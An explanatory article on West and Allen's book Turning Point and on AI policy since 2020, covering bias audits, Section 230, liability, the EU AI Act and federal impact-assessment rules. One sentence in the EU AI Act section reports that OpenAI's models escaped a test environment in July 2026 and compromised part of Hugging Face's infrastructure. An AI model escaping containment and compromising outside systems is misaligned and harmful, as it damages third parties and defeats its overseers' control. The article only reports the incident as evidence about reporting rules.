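# Turning Point by Darrell West and John Allen: its AI policy recommendations and their reception

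## What is Turning Point, and what did it say AI was changing?

*Turning Point: Policymaking in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* is a book by Darrell West and John Allen about how governments and companies should manage artificial intelligence (AI). Brookings Institution Press published it on July 28, 2020. Both men worked at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington. West, a political scientist, directed its Governance Studies program. Allen, a retired four-star Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings. The book followed their shorter report, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018).

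Turning Point opens with a chapter on what AI is, then covers health care, education, transportation, e-commerce and defense, followed by public distrust of technology, company ethics and a long list of proposals for government. West and Allen gave defense 52 pages, more than twice as many as any other sector.

At a launch event in August 2020, Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Allen said he wanted a book that "almost anyone could consult" to see how AI would affect them, which is why it has a glossary at the back. The next spring, at Brookings' *Policymaking and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he said the book was also partly meant for policymakers in Washington. For years, he said, programmers in Silicon Valley had in effect been writing regulations into their code, and policymakers had no idea what those regulations did.

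At the launch, West stated the thesis that AI could develop in good directions or bad ones, and that "the crucial variable in determining that future is going to be public policy." This thesis assumes that technology is neutral, so the same tools can improve lives in a democracy and serve surveillance in an authoritarian state. Allen estimated that policy had trailed new technologies in the past by as much as seven to ten years, and he thought AI left no room for such a delay. Meanwhile, companies had been making the decisions. In the opening chapter, *What is AI?*, West and Allen (2020) compare some technology firms to states because their engineers decide how people communicate and what information they see, mostly without detailed government oversight.

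Turning Point uses "policy" broadly, to include regulation, legal liability, corporate self-policing and public opinion as ways for people to keep control of AI. This makes its thesis hard to dispute, because it amounts to the view that human choices will settle the outcome, so the book's substance is in the particular choices it recommends. The belief that people will decide the outcome also helps explain why West and Allen thought film-style fears of machines enslaving humanity were overblown.

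### What counted as AI

West and Allen begin with the confusion over what "artificial intelligence" means. They note that in 2017 only 17 percent of 1,500 American business leaders said they were familiar with how AI would affect their companies. They take their definition from two Indian engineers, Shukla Shubhendu and Jaiswal Vijay, who describe AI as machines that respond to stimulation as people traditionally would, "given the human capacity for contemplation, judgment, and intention." From this definition, West and Allen draw three qualities that separate AI from ordinary software.

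Turning Point uses "intentionality" to mean that designers build an algorithm to act on live data, whereas a passive machine can only give a fixed response. The term does not refer to wishes or purposes. A trading program that detects a small difference in share prices and buys on it has intentionality. The threshold is fairly low, since a sensor system that adjusts the heating based on whether anyone is in a room also qualifies. Intelligence means finding patterns in data and using them to make decisions, typically through machine learning, in which software learns from examples without a programmer writing out every rule. Adaptability is the capacity to adjust as conditions change. Turning Point gives the example of a fleet of connected vehicles in which one car encounters a pothole and the others receive that information at once.

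On a podcast that Brookings rebroadcast as *Will artificial intelligence lead to utopia or dystopia?* (2020), Benjamin Wittes, editor of the security-law site Lawfare, asked West and Allen whether AI was distinct enough to build policy around, given that computers had been sorting large data sets and choosing advertisements for years. West answered that AI differed in its ability to learn and adapt. Allen said that older systems made automatic decisions and future ones would make autonomous ones. That is a difference of degree, and several of the book's examples, including the room sensor, are closer to the older systems. A law that adopted the book's definition unchanged would also cover many thermostats.

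Turning Point also separates narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would have human-like ability across most mental tasks. West and Allen considered all AI in 2020 narrow. Thomas Hemphill, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute in 2021, reports that they also included a sense of consciousness in their definition of AGI. That requirement matters because a machine might do every kind of office work without anyone being able to show that it felt anything. The Brookings glossary, updated in October 2021, omits consciousness and separates the two by the range of tasks a system can handle. A narrow system can detect fraudulent payments or pick a school for a student, but it cannot switch between such tasks as a person does. According to the glossary, experts were then debating whether AGI would take 50 years, 100 or more.

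### Health care, education, transportation and shopping

The sector chapters follow from a distinction between horizontal rules, which apply to every industry, and vertical rules, which apply to one industry and address problems specific to it, such as those of hospitals or cars. West told the interviewer Andy Fitch that privacy needs a horizontal rule because similar problems arise in many businesses and a weakness in one sector leaves others exposed.

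Turning Point's health care examples are mostly diagnostic. Software examines images for skin cancer, breast cancer and diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Other programs search for suspicious treatment plans or laboratory tests. For that use, the book relied on a Government Accountability Office estimate, which Hemphill repeats, that health care fraud, abuse and waste total $75 billion a year. The estimate does not measure how much of that money AI could recover.

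The danger in health care is algorithmic bias, meaning systematically unfair results for some groups, and it comes up again in nearly every sector. Gaps in the data often cause it. Developers trained many facial recognition systems mainly on white faces. West and Allen cite a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency for technical standards, in which algorithms misidentified African American and Asian American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. Even complete data can record past discrimination, as arrest records do. A bank that is not allowed to consider marital status can still estimate the odds of a divorce from travel, hotel and restaurant bills, an example West and Allen take from their Brookings colleague Aaron Klein.

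Wittes also pressed West and Allen on whether designers could build their own prejudices into a system before any data reached it. The reply turned to substitute measures, such as hotel bills, and the need for regulators to deal with them. But the remedy both men stressed on the Brookings podcast was more representative data, which would help reduce bias in facial recognition but do little about bias from arrest records or hotel bills.

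For health care, West suggested broader measures to Fitch: third-party audits, local pilot projects, and separate monitoring of results for different demographic groups. In a third-party audit, someone independent of a system's developer and user tests it. Monitoring by group looks like the most useful measure, since it can expose an unfair result whatever caused it.

The fullest education example in the opening chapter of Turning Point is school assignment. Software assigns places based on where pupils live and which schools their families want. West and Allen write that this works well when people agree on the criteria, but people often disagree. In a segregated city, a system that favors the neighborhood school will deepen segregation, and the person who decides how much each criterion counts may be a programmer with no training in settling such disputes.

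West was more hopeful about software that lets each student learn at their own pace, provided the student could get online. COVID-19 had just moved most schools online, and West said at the Brookings launch that 15 to 20 percent of Americans had no internet access at home. Hemphill's summary of the e-commerce chapter gives 89 percent with access, which would leave 11 percent without it. In a 2023 review for the journal *Science & Technology Studies*, Robles and Mallinson list the book's remedies as access to technology regardless of income, technology training for teachers, and changes to the structure of school systems, none of which settles how much a child's address should count.

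The transportation chapter covers self-driving vehicles, in which software combines data from cameras and other sensors, checks it against high-definition maps, and steers. West and Allen relied on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimate that full deployment would save 11,000 American lives a year. In interviews West tended to argue instead that human error plays a part in about 90 percent of accidents, and that software does not get drunk or distracted. He concluded on the podcast that autonomous vehicles were "definitely safer." The insurers' estimate is much more modest, since 11,000 is a little over a quarter of the roughly 40,000 people who were dying on American roads each year. Computers would not avoid every crash that involves human error, and they can make errors of their own.

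Liability for crashes was an unresolved risk. After a fatal crash involving an Uber test vehicle in Arizona, the possible defendants included the backup driver, the state, the company and the software developers. West and Allen saw the patchwork of state vehicle laws as the main obstacle, however, and proposed a common standard. West told Fitch that a manufacturer cannot build one model for Montana and a different one for Illinois.

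His forecast has proved more accurate than most from those years. In August 2020 he acknowledged that driverless cars had not become as common as predicted. He doubted that consumers would be buying them within the next few years and expected to see them first in ride-hailing, taxis and long-distance trucking. Two months later Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

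The main use of AI in e-commerce is recommendation. Amazon's software predicts what a customer will want and offers it. According to Hemphill, Turning Point says that recommendations drive an estimated 35 percent of the company's annual sales. That figure deserves some caution, because West presented a similar one in 2021, up to one third, as something companies had claimed, and because a shopper who buys a recommended item might have bought it anyway.

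One risk is that dynamic pricing, which changes prices with demand, can lead sellers to charge people more because of their race or where they live. The remedies Hemphill lists for this sector are loading docks in large new apartment buildings, trials of drone delivery, unions for independent contractors, and a federal law on data breaches, none of which deals directly with pricing. For online discrimination, West looked to a rule that would apply across sectors, extending existing anti-discrimination law from physical businesses to digital platforms.

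### Hyperwar

Much of what Allen said in public about military AI concerned uses other than weapons, such as aircraft maintenance. In his example, an aircraft's software detects a fault early, in flight, and signals the ground. By the time the plane lands, other software has found the right pages of the maintenance manual and the crew has the parts ready. He imagined a firewall between this kind of work, which he thought uncontroversial, and the use of force. *Turning Point* illustrates how seriously governments took military AI with the example of France, whose defense minister announced in 2019 that the country would raise its investment in defense AI to €1.5 billion by 2022.

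Hyperwar is combat so fast that waiting for a human decision puts a side at a disadvantage. Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain described it in a 2017 article, according to the Atlantic Council. Their reasoning is based on the OODA loop, John Boyd's model of how people decide in combat. A commander observes the enemy, orients (makes sense of the information), decides, acts, and begins again. Allen believes that the side that completes the loop faster generally wins, often regardless of the size of the armies.

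AI can shorten every stage of the decision loop. It speeds up the gathering and analysis of intelligence, and decision aids filter out irrelevant information and give the commander a workable course of action. The slowest component is then the person who must approve each strike (a human "in the loop"), or even one who supervises and can step in (a human "on the loop"). According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) summary of a December 2021 Defense Department session where Allen and Husain spoke, the time needed to complete the loop was increasingly likely to fall to near zero.

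The law of armed conflict, however, requires a commander to judge whether force is necessary, tell combatants from civilians, and use no more force than the mission requires. "We are nowhere near an algorithm that can do that," Allen said at the 2020 launch. He did not favor taking people out of the process, and in 2021 he said the United States was not producing fully autonomous weapons. He expected Russia to feel no such restraint. If he was right about both speed and Russia, a country that obeys the law puts itself at a disadvantage, and the book offers no solution. Hemphill reports that West and Allen weighed the ethics of giving up human control against the gains in speed and decision-making but left the ethical question unresolved.

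How serious the dilemma is depends on whether speed matters as much as Allen suggests. If the information is bad, a faster decision loop only reaches the wrong target sooner. A reviewer for NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, raised this objection to a later essay by Tim Grayson, a former program director at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, who had emphasized quicker decisions over better information.

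The chapter mostly recommends ways to keep up with rivals: more money for AI in national security, more people with scientific and technical training, stronger cybersecurity, and tighter export controls. In his talks, Allen emphasized negotiation more. He wanted the United States to discuss limits with China and Russia, as it had over earlier weapons, including agreements to place certain targets off limits to autonomous systems. He also thought AI should stay out of nuclear command. Spending to stay ahead can make such agreements harder to reach, which is a reason to start talking, as he urged, before any country has built the weapons in quantity. In an August 2018 Brookings survey, 45 percent of respondents thought the United States should develop AI weapons if adversaries were already doing so, and 25 percent thought it should not.

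### The surveys and the techlash

That poll was one of a series that West oversaw in 2018. Turning Point draws on the series in its chapter on the "techlash", the public and political backlash against technology companies and products. In May, Brookings researchers asked 1,535 adult internet users how positive they were about AI. Fourteen percent were very positive, 27 percent somewhat positive and 23 percent not very positive, while 36 percent did not know or gave no answer.

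This is weak evidence of a backlash. The positive answers outnumbered the lukewarm one by 41 to 23, and the question offered no plainly negative answer. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports a separate American survey from that summer in which people could express opposition. The results were similar, with 41 percent supporting the development of AI and 22 percent opposing it. People expressed more unease when the questions were more specific. In the Brookings poll, 49 percent expected AI to reduce their privacy, while 5 percent expected more privacy, and 38 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs.

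Self-driving cars did much worse in a July 2018 Brookings survey of 2,066 adult internet users, in which 61 percent said they were unlikely to ride in one and 21 percent said they were likely to. (Hemphill's review gives the second figure as 23 percent, but West used 21.) The researchers then told respondents that around 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year and asked whether self-driving cars would reduce accidents; 23 percent said yes and 55 percent said no. When they added that human error plays a part in 90 percent of accidents, the share saying yes rose only to 27 percent. The offer of a 10 percent discount on insurance raised the share likely to ride from 21 to 29 percent. The weak response to the safety argument was awkward for West and Allen, who expected self-driving cars to save thousands of lives and had no better argument for them.

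West thought distrust on this scale would bring regulation. Historically, he told Fitch, government has stepped in when a broad range of Americans came to dislike what an entire industry was doing. For some thirty years the federal government had mostly let technology companies decide what to build and sell. West saw states and cities beginning to end that arrangement. Several states had passed stronger privacy laws, some cities had restricted Airbnb rentals, and local governments had begun to limit police use of facial recognition. He expected national action to follow.

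The polls support this prediction unevenly. On AI in general, 42 percent wanted government regulation, 17 percent did not, and 41 percent had no opinion or gave none. On self-driving cars, 54 percent wanted government regulation "very much" and another 26 percent wanted it somewhat. However, Brookings ran the self-driving poll soon after fatal crashes involving such vehicles, so some of the demand may have come from temporary alarm.

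## How did the authors want companies held responsible for AI?

In a 2018 Brookings paper, West first proposed six remedies that companies could adopt themselves. He expected public distrust to bring regulation and warned that legislation would probably follow if the remedies failed. According to Hemphill's Cato Institute review, West and Allen recommended the same six in the ethics chapter of Turning Point. Their later proposals would let outsiders check a company's AI or make the company pay when it did harm.

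### From design to complaint

The six measures apply at different stages of a product's life. Suppose a company plans to sell software that screens job applicants. Its website already has a code of ethics that states its principles and how it handles ethical questions. Staff ethicists advise the executives and developers who decide what the software should do. The developers have been trained in the legal and social effects of their work as well as the technical side. They keep an audit trail, a record of how they built the algorithm and the choices they made. An internal review board examines the result. If the software later harms someone, the company provides a way to remedy the harm.

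West wanted the ethicists to report every year to the corporate board on the issues they had handled and how they had resolved them. The review board would represent a cross-section of the firm's stakeholders and also look at government contracts. At the Brookings launch, he said it should examine products before they reach the market so the company could anticipate and reduce problems. But in the 2018 paper he wrote only that companies should consult the review board, and he did not give it a veto.

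The remedy for people harmed by AI is the least developed step. West suggested "legal cases, arbitration, or some other negotiated process." These options differ greatly for an injured person. A court can order a company to hand over documents, while a company that designs its own complaints process can decide how much to disclose.

Brookings polled the public on all six measures in August 2018. Support ranged from 55 percent for hiring ethicists to 67 percent for both ethics codes and mediation when AI does harm, although the measures would have cost respondents nothing. In 2020 West told Fitch that more companies were hiring ethicists and adopting codes, and that some had review boards.

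### What annotated code can explain

On the Brookings podcast, West and Allen proposed that designers add a note in the code at each major decision point, stating what data the software draws on there, how they made the decision and on what basis. They pointed out that an AI system can have millions of lines of code, too many for even a professional to follow. If the software hurt someone, investigators could use the notes to find out what went wrong. West told Fitch that the notes would also let outsiders see which value choices the software contained.

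This works when a programmer has written the decision down. In the school assignment software described earlier, someone has to choose how many points a child gets for living near a school. A comment beside that number can explain the choice, and a parent or a judge can dispute it.

With a trained model, however, programmers write a fairly short program that adjusts numbers, called weights, until the model's answers fit the examples it learns from. Large models have billions of weights, which determine much of their behavior. Nobody chose these weights individually, so programmers can't write notes explaining them. A perfectly annotated training program would show how the company made the model but reveal very little about why the model rejected a particular applicant. Machine learning was already central to the book's definition of AI, so this was a weakness in 2020 too.

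Records of the data, training and tests can fill part of the gap, though they don't explain individual decisions. A data record shows where the examples came from and whom they represent, which would have exposed the face datasets made up mostly of white people. Training records can list the goal the engineers set, the examples they removed and the version that resulted. Test records show how often the system failed, and for whom, but only in the cases the testers tried.

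Their usefulness also depends on the people who keep them, as New York City has found. Since July 2023 a city law, Local Law 144, has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every such audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 of them in 44 reports. In 86 percent of the audits they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose, and in 62 percent they could not identify the job. Without version numbers, they often could not tell whether results changed between 2023 and 2024 because the tool had changed. Some auditors had used applicant scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats real people.

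### One bias audit, worked through

The New York law puts into practice a version of the third-party audits that West and Allen recommended. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not come from Turning Point.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 60 of 200 applicants from one group and 100 of 250 from another. The selection rates are 30 percent and 40 percent, so the impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.75. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and falling below it does not by itself prove illegal discrimination.

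The audit found a gap worth investigating. At a 40 percent rate, the first group would have had 80 people selected, 20 more than it did. If the tool treated the groups alike, a gap this wide would still occur by chance about three times in a hundred. However, just four more selections from the first group would have brought the ratio up to the 0.8 threshold.

The ratio is not enough to identify the cause. The groups may have differed in relevant experience, or the tool may have rewarded something irrelevant to the job. The ratio also does not show whether the people selected did the job well, or what a human interviewer did next. The New York audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so they can show no disparity even when a tool screens out older or disabled applicants.

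Missing information can greatly change the result. Suppose another 50 people applied without stating their group, and all of them belonged to the first one. If the tool rejected all 50, that group's rate would be 24 percent and the ratio 0.6. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 44 percent and the ratio 1.1. Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation on the real audits, 83 percent of which lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where the calculation was possible, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that assuming all the missing people belonged to one group is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

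Some tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the New York rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of scorers could still shut out nearly everyone in a group that does well by that measure. The rules also allow auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data.

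The law sets no minimum ratio and no automatic consequence for a bad result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. The employer pays for the audit, but an applicant who is unfairly rejected still bears the loss unless a discrimination claim succeeds.

Enforcement has also been weak. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, the head of the city department responsible, told the city council that her agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the job when the law passed, and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). A state audit that December suggested one reason for the small number of complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026),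 75 percent of the test calls that the State Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

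Whether the law applies depends heavily on employers' judgment. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, though an industry report had found that more than 98 percent used applicant tracking software, which often includes automated screening. Many of the companies without a known audit may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the law did not apply to them.

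### Discrimination law

A hotel that turns guests away because of their race is liable for discrimination and may have to compensate them. West's plan would extend such rules to online platforms, giving people a remedy when the same thing happens through a site such as Airbnb.

Illinois has since written a similar principle into employment law. Since January 1, 2026, its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to notify people when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Without notice, applicants have little reason to suspect that software screened them. Even with notice, an applicant sees one rejection and not the pattern across hundreds, so a published audit may be more useful to a lawyer than to an applicant who reads it on a careers page.

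### Platform immunity

West and Allen also wanted to define when companies are to blame, and to reconsider the immunity that online platforms enjoy. In the United States, that immunity comes mainly from Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for much of what their users post. Someone injured by a false post can sue the person who wrote it, who may be anonymous or have no money, but usually not the platform, so the victim often bears the loss. Narrower immunity would shift more of that loss to the platform.

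In 2020 the debate over Section 230 was mostly about posts and the algorithms that recommend them. Generative AI has added a harder case, because when a chatbot writes something harmful, there may be no other author to sue. If Section 230 covered the chatbot's words, the victim might be unable to recover damages from anyone.

Courts have not settled when Section 230 protects platforms that use AI. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that a federal court in California found in 2024 that a platform does not lose its protection by using generative AI to moderate users' posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that a platform that uses AI to improve or rewrite advertisements may have contributed enough to be liable for them. Appeals courts disagree even about recommendations. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that Section 230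 protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested terrorist content, while the Third Circuit held in 2024 that it did not protect TikTok when its algorithm recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI, which runs a chatbot service, had tried several defenses in a lawsuit without invoking Section 230. This suggests the company doubted that the law's immunity covered its product. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from that immunity.

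A decision of August 10, 2026 weakened Section 230's protection in a more procedural way. Meta had asked a trial court to dismiss claims against it, lost in part, and appealed at once, arguing that Section 230 made it immune. Writing for the Ninth Circuit, Judge Nguyen (2026) held that the section provides a defense to liability, not "immunity from suit," so the court could not hear the appeal at that stage. A platform that loses an early motion in that circuit may therefore have to keep paying for litigation even if it eventually wins under Section 230. This also gives plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks.

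West expected product liability law to govern most AI harm, and he wanted audit trails partly so that judges and juries could understand what a company had done. But a frank note about a known risk could become the plaintiff's best evidence, so companies that keep audit trails voluntarily are likely to record the least about the risks a court would most need to understand.

### Insurance

West and Allen supported both business and personal insurance against AI risks. With business insurance, a company pays premiums and the insurer compensates people to whom the company is liable, even if the company could not afford to do so itself. This does not help someone who cannot prove that the company is liable. Personal insurance can pay without that proof, but the people at risk have to pay the premiums.

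At the launch, Allen asked what would happen to car insurance once cars drove themselves, but did not answer the question. If drivers are no longer at fault, more of the cost should move to manufacturers and software companies, which would probably pass some of it on to buyers through higher car prices.

Insurance could also improve behavior, if insurers charged less to companies that test their systems well. That depends on insurers agreeing to cover the risk, and some of the industry has moved to exclude it. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A company whose policy contains one has to buy separate cover or pay for the harm itself, and if it cannot pay, the victim bears the loss.

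### Can ethics staff overrule executives?

Hemphill thought the internal safeguards could be important, but he asked whether they would have more than "advisory" authority with top executives. He also doubted that Americans would trust technology companies to appoint the right people to these positions.

Existing boards differ in whether their decisions are binding. Schuett notes in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* that Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's ethics committee advises the company's leaders. At Google DeepMind, an internal review committee played a key part in the release of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Under OpenAI's published rules of April 2025, an internal safety group reviewed the evidence on a model and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the final decision,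 which the board of directors could reverse. That is more than West asked for, but the safety group itself could only advise.

Companies can also abandon their ethics codes. In his 2018 paper, West quoted Google's promise not to build AI for weapons, but Google dropped that promise in February 2025.

The external measures partly address Hemphill's worries. A court can award damages without an executive's consent, and the prospect of paying them gives executives a reason to listen to an ethicist they could otherwise ignore. That makes discrimination law and narrower immunity the strongest measures, though they mostly work after someone has been hurt and has proved it. Audits on the New York model are much weaker because the employer hires the auditor, which brings back Hemphill's worry about who picks the people. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that issued "passed" verdicts even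 where most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

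## What did the authors ask governments to do, and what has been done since?

West and Allen first set out their advice to governments in their 2018 Brookings report, which made nine recommendations: give researchers more data without exposing personal information, spend more public money on unclassified AI research, train people for new kinds of work, create a federal AI advisory committee, work with state and local officials, regulate broad principles, take complaints of bias seriously, keep humans in control, and punish malicious use while improving cybersecurity.

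West and Allen wanted governments to decide what they hoped to get from AI and pass policies to achieve it. They opposed attempts to "crack open the 'black boxes'" of specific algorithms, which they thought would limit innovation. They used Europe as an example of what to avoid. The European Union had fined technology firms over data collection, and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was about to take effect. West and Allen predicted that self-driving cars would stagnate in Europe if the law was interpreted strictly, because the cars depend on detailed maps and constant location tracking.

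West and Allen relied on a description of the GDPR as a ban on any automated decision that "significantly affects" EU citizens. The actual rule covers only decisions that software makes alone, and it allows even those if the person explicitly consents, a contract requires them, or a law authorizes them. Amazon provided support for the 2018 report, and Allen sat on the board of SparkCognition, an AI company. Brookings disclosed both facts and said the conclusions were the authors' own.

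By 2020 Allen was much warmer toward Europe. At the Brookings launch he called the values Americans share with the EU "the perfect platform" for joint regulation and technical standards. Turning Point kept most of the 2018 list and, according to Hemphill's review for the Cato Institute, made many additions, including AI impact assessments, third-party audits, a revived Office of Technology Assessment and a national research cloud.

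Assessments and audits partly fit the position West and Allen took in their 2018 report, where they urged governments to focus on AI's effects on people. Both can measure those effects without anyone reading a system's code. In a Reddit question session about the book, West said the secret to regulating technology with good and bad uses was "the impact of the AI application on people." But both require someone to examine each system separately, and in 2018 West and Allen had warned against regulating individual algorithms. By the time of the book, they accepted more scrutiny of particular products than they had two years earlier.

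### Rules for every industry and rules for one

West used privacy to illustrate a horizontal rule. He told Fitch that the United States already had fairly strong privacy rules for education and health care but weak ones for e-commerce and consumer apps. Federal health privacy law requires a hospital to protect a patient's diagnosis, but it usually doesn't cover a store that infers the same illness from someone's purchases. A horizontal rule would protect the information wherever it ended up.

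A vertical rule might cover how a self-driving car should behave when a sensor fails. West advised matching the rule to the problem and regulating across the board only when the problem was that widespread. Much of the vertical system already existed. He told the Reddit audience that the Department of Transportation and state motor vehicle departments handled cars, the Food and Drug Administration and health departments handled medicine, and local authorities mostly handled schools.

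The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, combines the two. It sorts uses by risk in the same way across industries, bans a few, and puts heavier duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, credit and public benefits. It leaves most requirements for cars to existing vehicle law. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for makers of general-purpose models that August. Most of the high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for hiring and similar uses.

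According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the European AI Office about the incident. It also told the public, so the disclosure alone is weak evidence that the EU AI Act's reporting rules made OpenAI disclose it.

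The United States has no comparable law, and much of the debate there is over whether Congress or the states should write one. Federal preemption would let a national law override state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Plans for a federal framework include one from the White House and a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* (2026) attacks such plans as a route to government control of society. Congress was still considering preemption on November 19, 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026).

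West wanted a national standard for self-driving cars, and there is a strong case for one because cars cross state lines. There is less reason for one on how landlords use screening software, for example. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* argues that Congress should override fairly narrow categories of state law, one at a time and over several years, because the country has always divided authority over important new technologies this way. That approach is close to West's advice about matching rules to problems, but it would leave companies facing different state rules for longer, which is what he disliked about the laws on cars.

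### AI impact assessments

At the book's Brookings launch, West proposed AI impact assessments for publicly financed AI that affects large numbers of people, "like millions." An assessment is a written study of a system's likely effects on people and of ways to reduce the harm. West took the idea from environmental impact statements, which federal agencies have had to write since 1970 before major projects that could significantly affect the environment.

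In an invented example, a federal agency wants software to screen two million benefit applications a year for fraud. The agency first writes down the software's purpose and the alternatives to it, such as checking a random sample by hand. It then examines the data, because software trained on past investigations reflects where investigators used to look and may flag honest people in the same neighborhoods.

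Next the agency tests the software on old cases. Say 1 percent of the applications, or 20,000, are fraudulent. The software catches 80 percent of these, or 16,000, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 1.98 million honest ones, or 99,000 households, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

The errors may also fall unevenly. If a fifth of honest applicants have irregular earnings, and the software flags 12 percent of them but only 3.25 percent of the rest, those with irregular earnings are nearly four times as likely to have their payments held up.

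The agency could reduce the harm by paying people while it checks their claims, or by telling them why the software flagged them and letting them respond. It could also set a stricter threshold for flagging claims. If that threshold caught 60 percent of the fraud and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest applicants, the agency would miss 4,000 more fraudulent claims but wrongly flag 79,200 fewer honest households. The assessment shows this tradeoff, and an official has to decide whether to accept it.

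A weakness of the environmental model is that the law makes an agency study the damage and consider alternatives, but the agency can still build the road. An AI assessment on the same model would not stop the agency from choosing the harsher threshold, but it would make that choice harder to hide if the agency had to publish the assessment.

Federal agencies now have to write assessments for many of their own AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, issued the current rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21, replacing a Biden administration memo from March 2024. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) describes such documents as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into procedures. The 2018 report offered little between broad principles and individual algorithms, and memos like these are one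 way to fill that gap.

The Biden memo had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. The Trump memo merged them into one category, "high-impact" AI, as described in JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The category includes AI whose output serves as a basis for decisions about civil rights, health and safety, or access to housing, credit, jobs and government programs, according to ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025). Agencies must test these systems before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor the results. They had until April 2026 to document compliance and are supposed to stop using AI that does not comply.

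The benefits software would probably meet the federal definition. That definition depends on the kind of decision and does not include West's threshold of millions, so a tool that affects a few hundred patients can qualify too. The memo is narrower in another respect, because it governs only federal agencies, while West's phrase "publicly financed" could also cover a state or university that runs AI with federal money. Agencies must be ready to report their compliance to OMB, whereas environmental impact statements go out for public comment.

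Small pilot programs can be exempt from the requirements, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. The agency must publish the waiver and report it to OMB, the law firm Wiley writes in its summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*.

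An agency can also decide that a system is not high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026). If supporting a decision is enough to exempt a system from the rules, the agency in the example could say that its software only supports the caseworkers.

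The Department of Homeland Security has gone further. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on particular uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's publication rule should still apply when the department waives an OMB requirement. It is less clear what protects the bans the department wrote itself. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Wilkinson that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiration date.

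Some politicians oppose algorithmic impact assessments altogether. Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes an amendment by Senator Ted Cruz with four provisions aimed at these assessments, which states had already begun to write into law. The environmental precedent gives opponents some support, since a federal review found that full environmental impact statements took four and a half years on average. An assessment that slow would be useless for software that developers update every month.

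### Technical advice for Congress and the agencies

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress from 1974 until 1995, when the new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich stopped its funding. It had 140 full-time employees and a budget of over $20 million when it closed. West called the decision to defund it "stunningly poor judgment" because the internet was just taking off. In a later Brookings brief, *It is time to restore the US Office of Technology Assessment*, he proposed that a revived office hire ethicists, sociologists and lawyers as well as technical experts, and study the effects of technology on jobs, bias, safety and inequality.

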